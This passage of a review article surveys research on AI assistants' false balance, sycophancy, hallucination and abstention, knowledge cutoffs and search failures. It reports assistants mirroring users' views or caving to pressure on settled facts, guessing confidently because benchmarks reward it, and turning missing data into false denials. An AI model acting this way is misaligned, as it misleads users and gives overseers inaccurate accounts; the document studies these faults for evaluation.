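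Finer measures did show differences. Cheon counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus and found that they were almost three times as common in Llama's climate answers when the user expressed strong doubt. Another judge, shown pairs of answers to the same question, picked the one written for the doubtful user as more assertive in 63.6% of cases. Llama's rebuttals of common vaccine myths, however, contained less of this language when the user was doubtful. Phrase counts are crude because they can't show whether the sentence around a phrase is correct. Comparing answers in pairs seems more promising for checking whether a new version of an assistant handles settled questions better than the old one.

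The choice of topics also affects the result. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who gave five popular chatbots ten questions in each of five areas of health in February 2025. Two experts found problems in 49.6% of the answers. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) lists false balance between scientific and unscientific claims among the faults, and reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worse on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The 49.6% includes other faults too, so it is not a rate of false balance. But a reviewer who tests an assistant only on famous disputes like vaccines and climate change will probably underestimate how often it treats weak claims as serious ones on other topics.

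## Why models fail to rank competing views

Several things could lead an assistant to present greenhouse gases and the sun as equally good explanations of global warming. It may weigh evidence badly, give too little weight to the reliability of each source, or give way to a user who disagrees. Training a model to stay neutral on politics could also make it too neutral about facts. The balance of an answer can also change with the language of the question or the product version. Experiments support all of these explanations except the one about neutrality, which the studies below do not test directly.

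### Weighing evidence

Systematic reviews are a good test of whether a model can weigh evidence, because experts have already weighed it. Reviewers collect the studies on a question, judge the quality of each one and draw an overall conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 conclusions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit that reviews health care research. They turned each conclusion into a question about how one treatment affects an outcome, such as deaths or pain relief, compared with another treatment. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and a choice of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, or insufficient data.

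The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched it 60.4%. The models did best when the treatments clearly differed and worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain. They also did worse on evidence the reviewers had rated as less certain. Telling the models to grade each study's design first did not remove this pattern.

Three clinicians did only somewhat better, averaging 72%. Each answered 20 questions from the same material, spending about ten minutes per question. The figure is rough, but it suggests that many of the questions are hard for anyone working quickly. Cochrane's reviewers had far longer, since a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average.

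One question compared daily COVID testing of school contacts with ten days of isolation. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. None of the models gave the right answer. DeepSeek V3, given the same trial, answered "no difference", which is a stronger conclusion than the trial can support.

DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake, on a question about whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. Three trials had found no significant difference in their main analyses, and the reviewers concluded that there was none. One of the trials had found a benefit in secondary analyses, and because of these DeepSeek V3 called the evidence mixed and the effect uncertain. (Trials published in 2017 did find a benefit, but the model had only the earlier three to work from.) This is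 close to false balance, because the model gave a weaker result too much weight against a stronger one. Two thirds of the models got this question right.

Disagreement between studies seems to make the task harder. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the reviewers' conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. These figures probably overstate the effect, because DeepSeek V3 decided which conclusion each study pointed to. For a question with only one study, "agreement" just meant that the model had found the right answer in that study.

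So difficulty weighing evidence is one cause, at least for models from 2025 and earlier. It probably makes them too certain more often than not, since Polzak and colleagues found the models generally reluctant to answer "uncertain". But when a model can't reconcile two studies, it can avoid ranking them by listing both results.

### Ignoring how reliable a source is

A person who can't assess the evidence can still prefer the more trustworthy source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, they told it that a particular news site had given a number, and asked what it thought now. The number was sometimes correct and sometimes two or three times too high or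 too low. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in how reliable they were according to a combination of published ratings.

A model that took reliability into account would change its answer more when the number came from a more reliable site. The models did so in 51 to 52% of comparisons that held the question and the size of the error constant, where chance would give 50%. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, but both effects were tiny (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03).

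Larger and newer models were better at moving towards correct numbers and away from wrong ones, and GPT-5 was the best of the 13. But the larger and newer models were no better than the others at taking the source into account, so better general ability may not fix this problem.

The models knew something about how reliable the sites were. When the researchers had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The models then gave somewhat more weight to reliability, but still much less than their own ratings warranted. So part of the problem is that models make too little use of what they know about a source.

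The experiment presented one claim at a time, whereas an assistant with web search often has several conflicting pages in its input. Models might be more likely to take reliability into account when they see a health agency and an unknown blog side by side. The models also kept their first answer in nearly half of the trials, whatever the source, which left fewer trials in which reliability could affect the answer. However, two of the models did no better when the researchers presented the claim as a search result, so reasonable distrust of what users report doesn't fully explain the weakness.

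If models take little account of the source, their answers will depend heavily on which pages a search returns. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments about 107 debatable issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. All nine changed their position on many issues depending on which arguments were in the prompt. That isn't a fault on matters of opinion, but a model as easily swayed on a settled question could give a rejected view too much weight because the search returned several pages supporting it.

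### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could lead a model to soften a correct answer to a settled question into "there are two sides". Three studies from 2026 looked for such effects and got very different results.

The three small open models Cheon tested did not shift to false balance when users expressed doubt. On climate, Llama asserted the consensus more, Qwen showed a smaller increase and a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. A simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers could always tell a strongly sceptical prompt from a neutral one in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral may therefore have hardly changed because it failed to detect the user's doubt.

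*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) found that models often gave in to user pressure. The study used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose authors label their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models had to choose the right label, given varying amounts of the report's supporting text. In some prompts, the user pushed for a label at the wrong end of the scale.

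With no supporting text, Mistral-7B chose the right label for 52.9% of the claims. When the user added that researchers disagreed with that label, this share fell to 4.3%. Adding the report's description of the evidence raised it to 38.1%, and adding all the supporting text raised it to 58.6%.

More supporting text did not always improve accuracy. Under the same pressure, Gemma 3 12B was right on 26.9% of the claims with no supporting text, but on only 11.7% when given the description of the evidence and a list of research gaps. The researchers suggest that a list of gaps on its own makes it easier to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. Accuracy rose to 47.3% when the prompt also included the authors' explanation of their confidence. That is still low, given that the explanation uses the same standard terms as the labels and the model could often have copied the answer from it.

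The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure. Choosing "high" every time would have scored 53.9%, so the model's answers probably didn't depend on the user or the claim. As with Mistral in Cheon's study, resisting pressure doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weighing the evidence.

The third study, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), used another AI model to play the user in longer conversations. It tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, such as abortion, pension reform, free will and the shape of the Earth. In some conversations the simulated user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in others it argued one side for five turns without asking. An assistant counted as mirroring the user on a topic if its last reply sided with the user both when the user argued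 for the claim and when the user argued against it.

The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% in a debate. That is about 1.6 times as often, although the paper describes the increase as two to three times. In debates, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored the user on 94.7% of topics, Kimi K2 on 23.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 7.9%. Haiku also opposed the user on about a fifth of topics whichever side the user took, which is no better a way to rank views than mirroring.

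Only six of the 38 topics were settled science. Most assistants stuck to the evidence on these when asked directly, but some stopped doing so in debates about vaccines, climate change and evolution. Any single result is uncertain, because two runs of the same conversation led to the same verdict only 79% of the time.

### Why the three results differ

Differences between models can't explain why Cheon's findings conflict with those of Koneru and colleagues, because versions of all three of Cheon's models were also among the 19 that Koneru and colleagues tested. Mistral hardly reacted to doubt in one study and gave way almost completely in the other.

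A more likely explanation is that users in the two studies asked for different things. In Cheon's study, users expressed doubt but still asked a question, and the model could reply at length with the evidence. In the climate assessment study, the user named a label and added "Please rate it accordingly", and the model could reply only with a letter. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the models may have given some of the wrong labels more because the user told them to than because their assessment of the evidence had changed. Choosing between "high" and "medium" confidence is also harder than recognizing that humans are warming the planet, so the models were probably less reliable on that question to begin with.

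The debate study differs from both in its topics and length. On questions like pension reform, an assistant has no settled answer to defend. The judge, another AI model, also looked for signs that the assistant had conceded the user's arguments, and an assistant can concede a good argument without abandoning its view. In a sample of the debates, the share of replies that sided with the user rose as the debates went on, from 41% after the first turn to 78% after the fifth. When the user asked for an opinion, the share rose from 22% to 71%.

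Cheon also ran five-turn conversations about climate change, in which the user became steadily more sceptical. Llama's average score for asserting the consensus barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it fell by 0.38 on questions of fact and rose by 0.50 when Llama was correcting myths. These conversations covered few questions, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

Together, the studies suggest that a model rarely abandons a settled fact when the user doubts it only once. It is more likely to do so when the user tells it what verdict to give or keeps arguing. A reviewer who finds false balance late in a conversation can ask the same question in a new conversation, without the user's opinion. If the new answer ranks the views correctly, pressure from the user probably caused the false balance.

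### Training for political neutrality

Some developers want their models to hold back opinions on contested political questions. A model that learns to present both sides on abortion might start doing the same on evolution, since training on one kind of question often affects answers to others. This could explain false balance, but there is little evidence for it.

In the debate study, assistants usually answered a direct request for their opinion with a disclaimer such as "I'm an AI, I don't hold personal opinions". Yet when asked directly about climate change, evolution, homeopathy, the shape of the Earth, or ivermectin as a treatment for COVID, nearly all of the larger assistants ended up endorsing the scientific answer, whatever the user thought. Results for vaccine safety were more mixed. When assistants failed on a settled topic, they usually sided with the user, and hardly any stayed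 neutral. However, the simulated user was trying to get them to abandon neutrality, so a single ordinary question might get a more evasive answer.

Models' neutrality also seems to depend on how a question is asked. In Triedman and Shmatikov's test, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained only the question. Claude models were much less likely to refuse when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones. Neutrality that weakens so easily on gun control seems unlikely to be strong enough to change answers about evolution, although this is an inference from one family of models.

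None of these studies tests the idea directly. A proper test would compare how a model answers settled questions with and without neutrality training. Until a reviewer has that comparison, it is better to look for another cause first.

### Language, wording and product settings

A model can also balance the same topic differently depending on the language of the question. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A program then measured where the responses to the neutral request fell between the model's passages for and against.

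Language, mainly in combination with topic, explained 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral passages, and differences between models explained 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct for this with one adjustment per language.

These percentages cover only the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. The researchers attribute this mainly to the wording of the requests, since it remained when they removed randomness from the models' choice of words. But the requests also differed in content, so some of the variation is to be expected. On climate change, for example, one might ask for a news article about mitigation and another for a report on economic issues.

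Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the researchers' scale, more than changing the model did (0.085) but less than changing the language (0.284). The study used only one translation of each phrase, so part of the language effect may come from the translator's choice of words. A reviewer who compares two assistants or two languages should therefore ask each question in several ways.

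The neutral point shows whether a model is consistent, but not which version gives the evidence due weight. In a separate check, a judge model assessed whether models helped equally with both sides of a topic. Climate change was among the three topics with the most unequal help. Across all topics, the imbalance usually favoured the "pro" side, which for climate change meant supporting environmental policies. This is some further evidence that models have not become too neutral, although those requests were more about policy than the causes of warming.

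A company can also change an assistant's answers without announcing a new model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the credibility of ethnonationalist pseudo-science four times between October 2025 and February 2026, using both the companies' websites and their programming interfaces (APIs). Grok's Fast versions, which answer most users' questions on the social network X, gave scores of 70 to 75, while the other models gave 15 to 40. All the models performed about equally well on control questions about basic evolutionary science and a refuted theory of inheritance, so Grok's problem was specific to this subject.

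Grok's scores also changed overnight when an undocumented update turned erratic ratings into consistently high ones. In another comparison, a model gave a score of 75 through the API and, under the same name three months later, 5.5 on the website. The two tests differed in both date and interface, so either or both could explain the gap. Companies can put hidden instructions before a user's question, add safety filters, or send the question to a different version of a model, and outsiders usually can't see any of this. If a reviewer finds false balance on a website but can't reproduce it through the API, the cause may be the product's settings, which retraining the model would not fix.

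## Why a model guesses when it has no data

In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist on their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could have abstained by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which uses "hallucinate" to mean producing plausible falsehoods, gives two reasons for such guesses. The first stage of training produces a base model that is bound to get some facts wrong, and most tests that developers use to compare finished models reward a guess over "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, restates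 the argument and adds experiments.

### Facts missing from the training text

A model can spell correctly in sentences it has never seen because spelling follows patterns. Because birthdays follow no such pattern, a model can't infer one that its training text never gives, and a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A method dating back to Alan Turing estimates how often such gaps will come up. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species logged only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a text, called the singleton rate, indicates how many facts are missing from it.

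Now suppose a training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%. If new birthday questions come up in the same proportions as in the text, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model imitates text that gives dates, so it gives a date too, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365:

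0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9% of all birthday questions

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may have memorised the facts it saw once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a floor that is slightly lower than this estimate and holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

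W is the number of wrong answers for each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the first two corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the floor is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the floor would be less than 8%.

The birthday result is a special case of a result about sorting true statements from false ones. The list to be sorted is half true statements from the training text and half random falsehoods, and a statement is labelled true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus δ and another small correction. For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so it is wrong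 half the time and nearly all the birthdays the model writes will be wrong.

### What the proof assumes

The floor applies to well-calibrated base models. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration, because probabilities that are systematically too high or too low make a model worse at predicting text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would predict text very badly. Later training can move a model away from calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, so the proof does not show that errors are inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

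The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact is unrelated to the others and can be written in only one way. Errors in the text would probably raise the model's error rate. But many facts are related, and a model that has never seen a town's population can still estimate it from the number of schools, so the birthday example is close to the worst case.

*Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, shows that an earlier version of the argument was narrow. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a fact as a statement that the source documents can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it was true. The newer proof lets the researcher choose what counts as an error, which largely answers this objection.

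A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles tend to appear many times online, in reference lists and on authors' pages, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite a later experimental study that largely confirmed the link between hallucinations, calibration and the singleton rate.

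### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, then:

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. For example, a model that guessed a random date for each of 365 unknown birthdays would earn one point on average.

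A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers, and let each error cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain.

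Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last three columns give points per 100 questions, calculated from the first three:

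| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before only because it declined to answer some questions.

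Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A company that advertised accuracy would have a reason to leave this check out.

The argument about scoring is sound. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, training methods and models partly by test scores, but they did not measure how much of an assistant's guessing results from this. Raters who mark down hedged answers could also cause guessing.

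Some tests have also changed since 2025. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its widely used index of model ability. One test of factual knowledge makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not giving wrong answers. A wild guess on that test now lowers a model's expected score. Most of the index still consists of other tasks, such as coding, that are scored on success.

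### Telling a model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, each still scored below zero, which is the score for answering "I don't know" to every question.

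Small open models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four such models. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

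One of these models, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions when it needed to be only 50% sure to answer. When made to answer those 483, it got 32% right. Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following the rule. Reviewers should therefore check which questions an assistant declines as well as how many, because an instruction to admit ignorance may just make it decline almost everything.

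### When "no information" becomes "no"

A model with web search may still have no data, either because the search failed to find any or because none exists. Two of Perplexity's answers in the EBU study show how a model can respond to missing data with a false statement.

In one case, a model treated the silence of Georgia's public broadcaster as a denial that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. That silence would be evidence against a salute only if the broadcaster would certainly have reported one and the search would certainly have found the report. Even then, it would be wrong to attribute a denial to the broadcaster.

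In the other answer, the model mistook the absence of a Czech law on surrogacy for a ban. A couple who read that answer might have concluded they had to go abroad.

The correct answers here were "the site has nothing on this" and "no law covers this", so the model didn't need a fact it lacked, as it did for the birthday guesses. The EBU toolkit classes the first error as a failure of logic and the second as an unjustified generalisation. Neither case shows why the model went beyond the correct answer. Training on tests that give no credit for "no information" could encourage this, and Kalai and colleagues note that such tests reward guessing even when a model can search. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by checking, for every "no", "not" and "banned" in an answer, whether the source denies the claim or doesn't mention it.

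### Fewer refusals and more false claims

Assistants have become much less likely to decline questions about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating online. It sorts each reply into one of three groups: the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no real answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The debunking figures below are what remains after subtracting the other two:

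| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunks the claim | 51% | 65% |

False replies made up a little more than half of the drop in non-answers and debunking made up the rest, so the share of correct replies also rose. Among replies that took a position, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline figure.

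NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that used to cite their knowledge cutoff or refuse to discuss a sensitive topic now search the web, and may treat unreliable sites as credible. This explanation fits the timing of the change, but the audit didn't compare the same chatbots with search on and off. NewsGuard (2025) explained its June results in a related way, saying that accurate reporting on breaking news was often scarce or late while false claims spread quickly. A model that searches too early may find only the false version.

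The audit is designed to provoke errors. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard tests ten false claims with three prompts each. One prompt is neutral, another assumes the claim is true, and the third is written as if by someone trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The 35% is therefore not the rate of false answers to ordinary questions about the news.

It also amounts to only about 30 replies per chatbot, so one reply moves a chatbot's score by more than 3 points. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that Perplexity's share of false replies rose from zero to 46%, while Claude's was 10% and Gemini's 17% in the second year. Perplexity's increase is too large for a few replies to explain, but the gap between Claude and Gemini is about two replies.

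The results also vary a lot from month to month, partly because the claims change. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% false replies and 5% non-answers for 11 chatbots, compared with 35% false replies in August. Between August 2024 and July 2025, the false share hardly rose. The fall in non-answers is more certain, since it appears in both months and in other research. In the EBU study, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round.

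Later tests had mixed results. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compared chatbots with search engines, using false narratives from NewsGuard. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page were false. The chatbots failed less often. The same month, NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

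### Which models now decline when they should

Models have become better at this since 2025, though the best ones differ in how they do it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis with 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues would call this a penalty of 1, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

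Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led its ranking with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. Those two figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%, so it nearly always guessed when it didn't know.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined to answer about 9%. Most of its improvement over GPT-5.5 therefore came from more correct answers. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than two thirds of the time instead of declining.

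The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. On an updated set of questions, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, 4%. Of every 50 questions such a model doesn't get right, it declines about 48 and answers about two wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but on this evidence the two Gemini models look like the best choice for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

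However, a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because the measure doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered. On the earlier set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable, and even one company's figure can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

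Moon found that the way a test offers the option to abstain can also change the result. Another Artificial Analysis ranking, Decision Index v2 (2026), now uses ten different wordings for the "I don't know" option. It also gives confident answers more points than hesitant ones when they are right, and fewer when they are wrong.

Another way to test abstention is to ask about things that don't exist, since there is no correct answer to memorise. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that how a model handles invented concepts is a good guide to how it handles rare real ones, so a reviewer can add some invented names to the test questions. The paper also cites earlier evidence that training models to reason step by step makes them worse at abstaining, so a more capable version of an assistant still needs this check.

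Models that carry out tasks are less reliable at declining those they shouldn't do than these scores suggest. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 leading models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version they should carry out and one they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but they handled both versions correctly in only about 59% of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done and declined only 43.6% of those it shouldn't. The models were no more careful about tasks that would change something, such as a stored record, than about requests for information. The test is older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6, so newer models may do better.

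## Errors from outdated data and failed searches

An assistant can also get a question wrong when the answer is easy to find, because the model learned an older answer and a web search didn't correct it. A reviewer who finds such an error can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Did the fact change after the model's cutoff?** If it changed long before, the error may be an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge.
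2. **Did the assistant search?** Links or a visible search step usually show that it did. An answer with neither probably came from training alone.
3. **Did the search find the right page?** Open each cited page and check its date, then check that it contains the exact detail the question asks for.
4. **Did the answer follow the page?** If the page has the right answer and the assistant gave a different one, the model mishandled what it had.

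*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these failures. The researchers asked six chatbots about each day's news and sorted almost 1,500 errors by cause.

### Did the fact change after the cutoff?

Questions about fast-changing facts are the riskiest. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

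Comparing the date of a change with the model's stated cutoff is only a rough check, because the model's knowledge of a subject may end much earlier. *Dated Data* calls the date when that knowledge ends the effective cutoff, and located it by testing which dated version of a text, such as a Wikipedia page, a model predicted best.

This method requires a model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a program searched for dates after which the scores dropped. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff listed in the paper.

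Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, first from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text. But after the first drop, the model also declined to answer 46.8% of questions, up from 28.7%. If "I don't know" scored 0, as the scale implies, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 in both periods, so the first drop came from the model answering less often.

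The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and its knowledge of the news seems to end around October 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the model on American share prices, interest rates and economic statistics, and its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. GPT-5's knowledge of the same kinds of facts lasted until its stated cutoff in September 2024. Llama's result is less certain because it answered only 43% of the main questions correctly overall, compared with about 27% for guessing. Still, the difference between news and finance makes sense, because thousands of articles repeat a big news story, while far fewer mention one month's average exchange rate.

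Coverage also thins before the cutoff. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts taken from GPT-4.1, whose stated cutoff is June 2024. The collection had 232 entries with a death date in 2024, and the monthly count had fallen below 20 by June.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok 4 gave November 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. That was the cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT, so the model may have been repeating old text about them. Asking a model whether it knows a particular fact is also unreliable. GPT-5 said it knew 38% of the financial facts but picked the right value for 76% of the main set, including 61% of those it said it didn't know. Llama 3.3, by contrast, kept saying it knew facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A better check is to switch search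 off and ask several questions about the same subject, using questions whose answers changed at known dates.

### How a model judges today's date

A model has no clock, so unless developers put the date in hidden instructions before the user's question, it has to infer the date from its training.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the year in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, and they also had the model continue phrases like "In 1960 there". If "was" is the likelier next word, the model is treating that year as past. The first year in which "is" or "will" becomes likelier than "was" shows which year the model treats as the present. In 13 base models, that year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average.

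The researchers then trained a small model to use a date given in its instructions and tested it on 351 years. The model stated the given year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got the verb tense right 53% of the time.

A model can therefore give the right date and still write about a past event as if it had not happened yet. This may be why Copilot wrote that the NASA astronauts "are expected to return", though it could also have copied the tense from an old page. The 1.7% probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away, while assistants in use are usually only a year or two behind. When the instructions gave 2029, the small model's verb tenses shifted to match.

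### Did the assistant search?

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of several assistants why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen." ChatGPT added that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro was president "as of late 2025".

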